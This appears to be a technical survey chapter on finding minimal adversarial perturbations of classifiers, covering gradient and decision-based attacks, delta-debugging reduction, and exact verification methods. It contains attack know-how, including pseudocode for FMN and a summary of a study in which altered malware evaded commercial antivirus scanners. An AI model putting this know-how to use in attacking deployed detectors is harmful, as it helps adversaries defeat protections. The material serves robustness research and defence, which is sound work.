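*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack that uses the original input at every step. Like DeepFool, FAB approximates the boundary by a flat surface, but it finds two points on that surface, the one nearest the current point and the one nearest the original input. The next point is a weighted average of the two.

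The weight on the original's projection is the current point's distance to the approximate boundary divided by the sum of the current point's and the original's distances to it, up to a fixed cap. After the first step in the example, the distance is 0.069 for the current point and 0.553 for the original, so the weight would be about 0.11. The cap limits how much the search relies on the original's projection, because the approximation is accurate only near the current point.

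FAB also accounts for the limits on pixel values when it computes a projection. DeepFool ignores them and clips the result, which can leave the point short of the surface. When FAB finds an adversarial example, it keeps 90% of the perturbation and continues from there, so it follows the boundary towards the original input. At the end, it uses three more queries to find where the line between its best result and the original crosses the boundary. It can then restart from a random point at half the best distance so far.

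The attack has no step size to tune. Rescaling the logits does not affect it, because multiplying them all by 100 multiplies the score differences and their gradients equally. It therefore avoids one cause of vanishing gradients. But both DeepFool and FAB need a gradient for every rival class, up to 999 for ImageNet, unless the search covers only a few candidates.

A related attack by Brendel and colleagues (2019) starts from an input that the model already assigns to another class and follows the boundary towards the original input. Its success depends heavily on the starting point. In tests by Cinà, Villani and colleagues (*σ-zero*, 2024), the L0 version succeeded on only 14.7% of images for one CIFAR-10 network when it had to find its own starting point, but on all of them when the researchers supplied one. The first figure alone might have made the network look robust.

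### An adjustable radius

Other methods limit the size of the perturbation and adjust the limit as they go. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an L2 attack from 2018, takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to a set length, the radius. The radius shrinks if the result flips the classifier and grows otherwise. DDN needs only one gradient per step and doesn't have to search for a constant c.

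*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms. When any wrong class counts as success, its attack, FMN, works as follows, where m is the margin, p is the chosen norm and q is its dual.

```
r = 0;  radius = 0;  best = none (size infinite)

for k = 1 to K:
    g = gradient of m at x + r
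    gamma = rate of change of the radius at step k
    alpha = length of the gradient step at step k

    if m(x + r) < 0:                             # success
        if size_p(r) <= size_p(best): best = r
        radius = min(radius * (1 - gamma), size_p(best))
    else if best = none:                         # no success so far
        radius = size_p(r) + m(x + r) / size_q(g)
    else:                                        # failure after a success
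        radius = radius * (1 + gamma)

    r = r - alpha * g / size_2(g)                # gradient step
    r = project(r, radius, p)                    # back inside the radius
    r = clip(x + r, 0, 1) - x                    # keep the input valid

return x + best
```

Until the first success, FMN sets the radius with the linear formula, the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. For the score x₁² + x₂ − 3, the first radius is 2/√17, or 0.485. If the gradient step covers that full distance, the second radius is 0.485 + 0.069 = 0.554, almost exactly the true distance. After that, the search moves back and forth across the boundary, shrinking the radius after each success and enlarging it after each failure. Gamma and alpha decrease over the run to damp these swings. The listing tests each point at the start of the next pass, so the last point needs a separate test.

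The projection depends on the norm. For L2, it scales the perturbation down if it is too long, and for L-infinity, it caps the size of each change at the radius. For L0, it keeps only the largest changes, as many as the radius allows. For L1, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero, until the total is within the radius. With a radius of 0.6, changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which shows how L1 attacks leave some features unchanged.

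DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, even when it is already shorter. Pintor and colleagues explain that with other norms, especially sparse ones, this stops the search from exploring nearby points. They also replaced DDN's cross-entropy loss with the margin, which is less prone to saturation.

FMN's main weakness is its step sizes. If they shrink too soon, the search stops before following the boundary to a good point, and if they stay large, it keeps jumping across the boundary. Even with a good schedule, it may settle at a point that is nearest only locally.

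*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable, and tunes the settings for each classifier. It first runs the attack with a few sets of settings and records the median perturbation size for each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts this median for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses the predictions to choose the next settings to try, and updates the statistical model after each run. The best settings can differ between classifiers, so a new classifier needs a new search. Because the settings are tuned for the median, they may suit typical images better than unusually difficult ones.

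*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts a fixed-budget attack called APGD (auto-projected gradient descent) into APGD-min, the newest attack in this group. APGD adjusts its own step size but keeps the radius fixed, so finding a minimum would require running it at many radii. APGD-min changes the radius during a single run, for L1, L2 or L-infinity. It estimates the starting radius from the gradient, as FMN does, then shrinks it towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure.

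A step that suits a large radius may be too long for a small one, so APGD-min scales its step size in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints it can also halve the step and return to the best adversarial example so far. This addresses a badly chosen step size, but the search remains local, so Scionis and colleagues also use random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

### Changing as few features as possible

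L0, the number of changed features, is the hardest of the four norms for a gradient search. Shrinking a feature's change from 0.5 to 0.001 doesn't lower the count, which drops only when the change is exactly zero. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the search can't use it to choose which feature to restore. Cinà and colleagues point out that finding the true L0 minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

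The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2015, avoids the count by choosing features one pair at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how changing each pair would affect the target class's score and the combined score of all the other classes. Among the pairs that would raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the others, it changes the one for which the product of the two effects is largest in magnitude. It repeats this until the classifier outputs the target class or the number of changes reaches a limit.

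Carlini and Wagner identified two weaknesses in JSMA. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 36 billion pairs of features, too many to check at every step. JSMA also treats all the other classes as equally important. If a change raises the target's score by 10 but raises the score of the least likely class by 15, JSMA may reject it, even though the classifier had no chance of predicting that class.

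Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, then multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributed, and fixes the least useful one at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set as minimal but possibly not the smallest. The set may not even be subset-minimal as defined in the previous section, because the search stops at its first failure without testing whether a different pixel could be fixed instead. A failed L2 attack also doesn't prove that no suitable perturbation exists.

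σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth approximation. Each feature that changes by r contributes

r² / (r² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. The total is close to the true count when the changes are large or zero, and it has a gradient in between. The attack divides the total by the number of features and adds a penalty based on the margin, with no constant c to tune. The penalty vanishes once the class flips. From then on, the gradient comes only from the approximate count, so the search moves toward fewer changes until the flip is lost.

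With the approximation alone, the attack changed every feature by a small amount, so σ-zero also resets every change smaller than a threshold to exactly zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises after a success and falls after a failure, and these adjustments get smaller as the run goes on.

σ-zero scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1 and takes a first step of size 1, so only features whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest can pass the threshold. Later steps can bring back a feature that the first step excluded, but they may miss a group of features that work only in combination. The attack treats each colour channel separately, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel counts as three changes.

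### Grouped changes

A few scattered features may be the smallest set by count, but they are hard to interpret. Group-sparse attacks instead minimise the number of groups of neighbouring features that change, which tends to produce connected patches. Defenders can describe and look for a patch more easily than isolated pixels.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi et al., 2025) uses overlapping groups, so that a patch of changes can form anywhere. Suppose the groups are features 0–3, 2–5, 4–7 and 6–9. Changing features 2 and 3 affects two groups, while changing features 2 and 6 affects all four. The paper's attack, ATOS, uses a smooth count of the affected groups, so it penalises neighbouring changes less. ATOS becomes an ordinary L0 attack when each group is a single feature, and it counts whole pixels when each group is a pixel's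 three colour channels.

ATOS adds a second penalty, on the largest change, because a patch with no limit on its intensity is often plainly visible. As a penalty method with two constants, it can produce different patches for the same image depending on the values chosen. It also uses cross-entropy, so saturated outputs may cause the same trouble as they did for L-BFGS.

Earlier group-sparse attacks, including StrAttack and GSE, used other methods to build connected patches, but Heshmati and colleagues report that they often failed to flip the classifier or did not always produce a structured patch. They also argue that ATOS patches show which regions matter to a network. This argument is strongest for networks trained with adversarial examples, because perturbations that flip these networks tend to look meaningful to people.

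### How concentrated L1 attacks need to be

L1 attacks usually make large changes to a few features, which can look like evidence that those features were necessary. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by capping how much any one feature could change while keeping the total L1 budget the same. They applied the cap to three attacks, including FMN, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

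On ordinary networks, the attacks rarely needed large changes to individual features. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, capping these changes at 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest change typically fell by 80%, and the perturbation covered nearly three times as many features, by a measure that gives less weight to small changes. For FMN on one CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate only from 96.0% to 92.3%. The L1 budget was 4, so an attack that used all of it under this cap had to change at least 64 features.

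The attacks had to apply the cap from the start. When the researchers ran an attack without the cap and clipped its result afterwards, success was up to 88 percentage points lower, because the attack could not compensate by changing other features. So if trimming a finished perturbation undoes the flip, an analyst can conclude only that this perturbation needed its large changes. Another perturbation with the same budget might flip the classifier without them.

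Adversarially trained networks varied much more, and no single cap suited all of them. The experiments also showed that the uncapped search missed some adversarial examples within its budget. For one ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 raised the success rate of the L1 version of APGD from 63.5% to 67.3%, even though a cap only removes options and so cannot make the best possible attack stronger.

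## Searching without gradients and reducing a known attack

Gradient methods start at the original input and look for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. This doesn't work when only the predicted class is visible, because small changes to the original all leave that class the same. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that the classifier already assigns to another class, however different it looks, and move it closer to the original while keeping its predicted class different from the original's.

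The same idea works on a known attack made of separate edits, such as changed words or altered fields in a file. An analyst who has the original input can undo edits as long as the classifier's output stays flipped. The remaining edits are a natural starting point for a signature.

### The Boundary Attack

Bisection between the starting point and the original finds a point on the boundary, but usually not the nearest one. The classifier from the previous section has score x₁² + x₂ − 3, and the original input is (2, 1). From a starting point of (2, −4), bisection ends at (2, −1), a distance of 2 from the original. The nearest boundary point is only 0.554 away, so the search has to continue along the boundary.

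*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which searches without gradients by taking a random walk. If any wrong class will do, the attack draws random pixels until the model gives a wrong answer, then starts from that image. For a particular target class, it starts from a picture of that class. In each round, it takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same and checks the class. If the class is still wrong, it moves slightly towards the original and checks again. It keeps only moves that leave the class wrong.

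The attack also adjusts both step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. A much lower share means the boundary curves too sharply for steps of that length, so the attack shortens them. The search ends when even tiny moves towards the original input fail.

This method found perturbations about as small as those of the gradient attacks of its time. On one ImageNet network, its median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's, and on a CIFAR-10 network it was slightly shorter. It also worked on networks with defensive distillation, since it doesn't use the gradients that this defence hides. On handwritten digits, the perturbations were only about 8% longer for the distilled network than for the ordinary one.

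The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per ImageNet image, whereas DeepFool needed only 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, it converged to two different perturbations of similar size. Two analysts with the same image and model could therefore find different "smallest" changes.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away its failed steps, although each one shows where the boundary isn't. HopSkipJump, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), uses failures and successes alike to estimate a gradient. From a point on the boundary, it sends out B short probes in random directions u₁, …, u_B and computes

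(1/B) · (a₁u₁ + … + a_B u_B)

Here a is +1 if the probe lands in the wrong class and −1 if it lands in the original class. Movements along the boundary tend to cancel out, so the average points roughly straight across it.

Each round has three steps:

1. Bisect between the current point and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the gradient there from the probes.
3. Step away from the boundary, deeper into the wrong class, halving the step if it lands in the original class.

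The step away changes the line along which the next bisection runs. If the gradient estimates in the example were exact, the first bisection would end at a distance of 2 and the next three at 0.667, 0.587 and 0.566, approaching the minimum of 0.554. Chen and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the method approaches a point where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. As with SuperDeepFool, that point may be only locally the nearest.

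The probes must be short because the boundary is only locally flat. But bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, and if the probes are shorter than the remaining gap, they all return the same class and give no information. HopSkipJump therefore sets the probe length to the current distance divided by the number of features, and bisects until the gap is small enough for probes of that length. Under its L2 rule, the bisection takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

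The attack uses most of its queries for probes. It makes 100√t probes in round t, or about 2,250 over ten rounds, compared with 180 queries for bisection on CIFAR-10. Its gradient estimates are still rough. With 100 random probes and 3,072 features, the estimate is typically about 82° from the true gradient, where 90° would be no better than chance. Reducing the angle to 45° would take about 4,800 probes.

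The table shows the median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured on one network for each dataset.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
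| ImageNet, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The ImageNet searches had not converged after 25,000 queries, so these distances depend on the query budget as well as the network. Targeted attacks are harder partly because they start from an arbitrary image of the target class, which can lead to a poor local minimum.

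Query counts also matter to defenders, who can limit the rate of requests or watch for long runs of nearly identical queries. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed at the time, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours.

### Recent decision-based methods

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides decision-based attacks into random searches, like the Boundary Attack, and methods that estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, like HopSkipJump. It points out that the estimation methods fail where the boundary curves sharply, because a flat approximation no longer fits. *GuidedRay* (2026) notes that most existing methods focus on shrinking a perturbation once they have a useful start. Its attack uses images of the target class to look for better starting directions.

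According to *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* (2026), gradient estimates from a limited number of probes are reliable only for a few important pixels. Random fluctuations dominate the estimates for the rest, so changes often remain in pixels that don't help the attack. An analyst who treated every changed pixel as part of the signature would include these irrelevant pixels.

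*SeRI* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), short for sensitive region identification, starts with an existing perturbation and selects a region of the image. It makes two new versions, one with stronger changes in that region and one with weaker changes, and compares how far each is from the decision boundary. It then splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the comparison. This produces a sensitivity score for every pixel using only predicted classes.

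The linear classifier with weights (4, 3, 0) and score 6 shows why the comparison works. A perturbation that lowers all three features equally reaches the boundary at an L2 length of 1.48. Halving the third feature's share reduces the length to 1.29, because that feature has zero weight. If we instead double the first feature's share, the length falls to 1.34, because that feature has the largest weight.

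Wang, Zuo and colleagues report that the method made leading decision-based attacks markedly more efficient on two datasets, in both targeted and untargeted settings. Its heatmaps could help an analyst decide where to look, but a continuous score doesn't show which changes are necessary to flip the classifier. The analyst still has to remove some changes and test whether the rest still flip it.

*Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) uses an image generator to make natural-looking edits that flip the class, without trying to keep the change small under a norm. The search begins with strong edits and weakens them over several passes.

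### Delta debugging

Removing unneeded edits is an old problem in software testing, where a programmer wants the shortest input that still crashes a program. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, an algorithm that automates this using only a list of changes and a test that shows whether the failure still occurs. For a classifier, the test applies some of the edits to the original input and checks whether the class flips.

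The algorithm removes large groups of edits first and smaller ones later:

1. Split the edits into two groups and test each group alone. If one flips the class, discard everything else and start again with that group.
2. If no group works alone, leave out one group at a time. If the rest still flips the class, discard the group that was left out and continue with groups of the same size.
3. If neither approach works, split the edits into twice as many groups and repeat.
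4. Stop when every group is a single edit and none can go.

Suppose an attack makes eight edits, and the class flips only when edits 3 and 6 are both present. The algorithm proceeds as follows, skipping tests it has already run.

| Test | Edits applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | Neither flips the class, so use four groups |
| 3–6 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} | None flips the class |
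| 7 | {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | Flip, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | {3, 4, 7, 8} | No flip |
| 9 | {3, 4, 5, 6} | Flip, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | None flips the class |
| 14 | {4, 5, 6} | No flip |
| 15 | {3, 5, 6} | Flip, so discard 4 |
| 16 | {3, 6} | Flip, so discard 5 |

Neither edit causes the flip alone, so the algorithm stops at {3, 6} after 16 tests. Undoing the edits one at a time would have taken only eight. Grouping saves tests when the list is long and few edits matter. If a single edit out of 1,024 causes the flip whatever else is present, delta debugging finds it in at most 20 tests. The worst case for n edits is n² + 3n tests, or about a million for 1,024.

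Zeller and Hildebrandt's experiments included both very fast and very slow reductions. Their algorithm reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line in 57 tests. It also cut a random input that crashed a program called flex to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, but then needed more than 10,000 additional tests to remove one more character, because nearly every remaining character was necessary and the algorithm had to check each one.

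A variant of the algorithm looks for a single edit that flips the class when added to a set of edits that doesn't flip it. In the example, {1, 2, 3, 4} doesn't flip the class, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} does, and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} doesn't, so three tests identify edit 6. This is much faster, but it doesn't show that edit 3 is needed too.

### What a reduction can miss

Delta debugging guarantees only that undoing any one of the remaining edits would lose the flip, a property that Zeller and Hildebrandt call 1-minimality. Undoing several edits at once might still leave a smaller set that flips the classifier. The algorithm doesn't try every combination, because n edits have 2ⁿ subsets.

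The algorithm can therefore fail to remove unnecessary edits that interact. Suppose that edits 4 and 5 in the example each block the attack alone but cancel each other out when both are present. The first 13 tests give the same results as before, but removing just one of them now leaves the other to block the attack, so the algorithm stops at {3, 4, 5, 6}, although {3, 6} would still flip the class. A signature built from this result would include two unnecessary edits.

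The order of removal also matters, as it did for a AND (b OR c). If edit 8 could flip the class on its own, an analyst who undid edits one at a time would end with {8} or {3, 6}, depending on which they tried first. A signature based on either set would miss an attack that used the other. The Mozilla page had several tags of the type that caused the crash, but delta debugging returned only one. Zeller and Hildebrandt suggest running the algorithm again on the remaining input to look for other causes.

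The reduced input may also fail for a different reason from the original. One random input of 1,000 characters shrank to two when any crash was accepted, but those two characters triggered a different bug. When the program had to crash at the same place, with the same chain of function calls, 60 characters remained. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is to require the same wrong class throughout the reduction. This makes the reduced set more relevant to the original attack, though often larger.

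Reduction can also be part of an attack. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an image attack called Pointwise that first causes an error, then greedily restores pixels as long as the error persists. *RLGPA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to plan the granularity of a similar search for sparse changes.

### What reduced malware samples revealed

In *MAB-Malware* (2020), Song, Li and colleagues used reduction to study malware detectors. They altered Windows malware in ways meant to preserve its behaviour, until a detector classified it as harmless. They argue that small alterations are useful because they show which features caused the error and are less likely to break the program. Earlier researchers had seen little reason to keep alterations small, since users rarely inspect a program's bytes.

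Their procedure undoes each alteration in turn and leaves it out if the file still evades detection. If the alteration is necessary, the procedure tries to replace it with a smaller one that affects fewer features. If a change that affects only the file's hash is enough to evade detection, the detector must have relied on that hash. Finally, the researchers run the reduced file in an isolated environment to check that it still behaves like the original.

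Usually only one or two changes were needed. The team tested two openly available machine-learning models on 5,000 samples and the file scanners of three commercial antivirus products on 1,000. The two models relied mainly on the overall distribution of bytes. All three commercial scanners relied partly on the number of sections (the named blocks that make up a program file). One also relied on an exact hash of the code, and another on section names.

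These conclusions depend on a list of features that the team thought the detectors might use. If a detector used a feature not on the list, the procedure would attribute the evasion to something else. The procedure also makes only one pass through the alterations, so its result can depend on their order.

The size of the reduced change did not reliably indicate how easily a detector could be fooled. Changing one byte evaded a commercial scanner for a few dozen samples, while the machine-learning models generally required larger changes. Yet the attack evaded those models for 74% to 97% of samples, compared with 32% to 48% for the commercial scanners.

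Song and colleagues advise developers to check whether their detectors depend on features that are easy to change, but warn that ignoring all such features can reduce accuracy. They suggest that commercial products may use simple features to keep decisions fast and false positives low. These products also have other defences. When the team ran 30 altered ransomware samples, two of the three products blocked them. The third missed all 30 when offline but detected them when online.

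### Reducing a change in gene expression

Reduction also works on biological data. Fievet gives an example in the documentation for *adverSCarial*, a package for testing programs that identify cell types from gene activity. One such program, CHETAH, correctly labelled a group of dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, and no single-gene change altered that label.

Fievet began with 17 candidate genes whose activity differed between dendritic cells and monocytes, another type of immune cell. Fievet then used a random walk to search for smaller sets that still changed the label, setting each gene to a very high or very low value or leaving it unchanged. The successful sets shrank from eight genes to seven, five, four, three and two. Setting just HLA-DQB1 and HLA-DPA1 to very low values was enough to change the label.

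No single-gene change had worked, so both genes are probably necessary, but the walk didn't rule out other pairs. The three-gene change made "monocyte" the most common label in the group, but after the two-gene change the most common label was "undetermined", with 48% of the cells. An analyst trying to explain why CHETAH mistook dendritic cells for monocytes would therefore need the three-gene set.

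## How close the methods come to the true minimum

Any successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A lower bound requires a proof that no change below a given size flips the classifier's output, and failed attacks can't prove this, however many are tried. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact minimum.

### Proving that no smaller change works

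Most exact methods work on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the smallest change is easy to find, but the number of possible on-off combinations makes the full problem hard.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the procedure:

score = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

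The original input, (0, 0), has a score of 2, and the decision switches when the score crosses zero. Suppose an attack finds (1.2, 0), where the score is −0.4. The L-infinity distance to the boundary is then at most 1.2. A verifier can try three methods, each requiring more computation than the last, to find out whether a change of size 0.8 could also flip the decision.

The method that needs the least computation bounds each unit separately. If both features stay between −0.8 and 0.8, each unit outputs at most 1.6, so the score is at least 2 − 1.6 − 1.6 = −1.2. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a flip. The bound is also too low, because the units can't both output 1.6 at once, since one needs x₂ = 0.8 and the other needs x₂ = −0.8.

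A linear relaxation accounts for this conflict. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it, here half the unit's input plus 0.8. The x₂ terms cancel when the two lines are added, so the score is at least 0.4 − x₁. In the worst case this bound is −0.4, which is closer but still inconclusive.

The last method splits the problem into cases. If the first unit is off, the score is at least 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. If the first is on and the second is off, the score is again at least 0.4. If both are on, the score is 2 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.4. So no change of size 0.8 flips the classifier. The same argument works for every size below 1, and the point (1, 0) lies on the boundary, so the exact minimum is 1.

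Without splitting, the separate bounds rule out only changes smaller than 0.5, and the relaxation rules out only those smaller than 0.667. Certified lower bounds like these are valid and take relatively little computation, but they may be far below the true minimum.

Modern verifiers combine these steps in a procedure called branch and bound, which splits a case only when its bound is inconclusive. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens upper and lower bounds together, and stops when they are close enough or when either one settles the question. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, its upper bounds were much tighter than those from a standard gradient attack.

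Mixed-integer programming hands the splitting to a general-purpose solver. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four constraints describe its output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The variable a must be either 0, which forces y to be 0, or 1, which forces y to equal z. The solver can then minimise the size of the perturbation directly, while requiring another class to score at least as high as the original one. Allowing a to take fractional values recovers the linear relaxation, which the solver uses to discard whole groups of cases without examining each one.

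With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that handled every network in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extended the result to deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so attacking the network amounts to solving the formula.

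They also show why lower bounds are harder to obtain than upper bounds. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network once, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and nobody knows of a comparably short check that works for every network. Under a standard conjecture, choosing parameters that make a network robust on even a single input is harder still. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences. All these results concern the worst case, and many real networks are easier.

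### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The main test of verifiers is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compared 13 tools on standard hardware. In most of the image tasks, the tools had to determine whether any change within a fixed radius could flip a classifier. Finding a minimum is harder because it takes several such answers at different radii. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound.

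| Images | Networks | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16, with 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network with 17 convolutional layers | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two vision transformers with 2 and 3 layers | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | Six convolutional networks, on cases chosen to be hard | 38 of 60 |

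The largest network was the easiest to verify, partly because some of its tasks allowed only one pixel to change. Difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of ReLUs that could be either on or off within the radius. That number grows with both the radius and the size of the network. One set of tasks in the competition uses networks rewritten to have more of these ReLUs, which makes them harder to verify even though they give the same answers as the originals.

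The best tool can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. The six convolutional networks in the last row were trained this way. That benchmark's designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 cases from these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, and it timed out on 5%. The worst result was for a wide CIFAR-10 network, attacked with changes of up to 2/255 per value. The tool proved that 60.3% of the test images were safe and timed out on 14.3%, so the true share of safe images is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

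Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this is weak evidence that it outperformed the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known adversarial examples, so false proofs would be hard to spot. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other tasks.

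Rounding also causes problems near the decision boundary, where a minimal perturbation ends. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can put the same input on opposite sides of the boundary. Ladner and colleagues chose one reference program to check counterexamples, but acknowledge that no such rule resolves every borderline case.

L0 distances need their own methods because an attacker who may change five pixels can set them to any valid value. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing them all. If the margin has a linear lower bound, the worst set consists of the five pixels that can lower the bound most. When that bound is inconclusive, *FocusBranch* divides the sets into groups by how many of the changed pixels must fall within a chosen region, then computes a bound for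 each group. It uses mixed-integer programming only for single sets of five that remain undecided. At five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on small fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool.

### Attacks compared with exact minima

Exact minima can be computed for small networks, and two groups have used them to measure how far attacks overshoot. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on a small network with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, which classified 97% of digits correctly.

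The minimum distance was found with Reluplex, an exact solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. The search started with zero as the lower bound and the attack's result as the upper bound, then bisected until the gap was below 0.001. Each call to the solver is slow, and the search takes about six calls from a typical L-infinity starting distance of 0.042 and about 13 from a typical L1 distance of 7.6.

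The team attacked ten images, trying to make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong digits. They repeated this on a second network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained to classify generated adversarial examples correctly. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Attack's average distance | Average exact minimum | Average gap |
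|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to support the 34.9% figure. Some individual errors were much larger than the other averages. In many cases, the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in the wrong local minimum. The attack found the true minimum when given a small first step towards it, but random first steps seldom helped. If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too, so agreement between several runs on one image is weak evidence that they are all near the minimum.

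Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, using about 2,250 handwritten digits and about 2,250 CIFAR-10 images. Their 18 networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For each image, they took the smallest L-infinity distance found by a pool of six attacks plus random noise, then computed the exact minimum with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver. The pool's distances exceeded the exact minimum by an average of 4.1% for digits and 2.2% for CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

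The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on a single processor core. A second pool with faster settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer and did nearly as well, with average errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained about 99% of the variation in the true minimum distances, so someone who needs only the distance could correct for most of the overshoot.

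These results are encouraging for pools of attacks, but they exclude the 12% of digits and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which MIPVerify failed to establish the minimum. If the attacks also did worse on those images, the true average errors are larger. The networks were also weak by modern standards. Even with ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Nobody has comparable figures for large networks, because their exact minima are unknown.

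Marro and Lombardi also turned distance measurement into a defence, called Counter-Attack, which attacks every incoming input and flags it if a small change alters its class. If someone has moved an image across the boundary with a change of size 0.03, the original lies within 0.03 of the altered image and has a different class. An exact attack with that radius is therefore certain to flag the altered image. An ordinary attack might miss it, but every input it flags is close to the boundary. A method based on lower bounds never passes an input that is too close, but may also flag some that are farther away. All of these methods can also flag genuine inputs that happen to lie near the boundary.

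### Measuring attacks against each other

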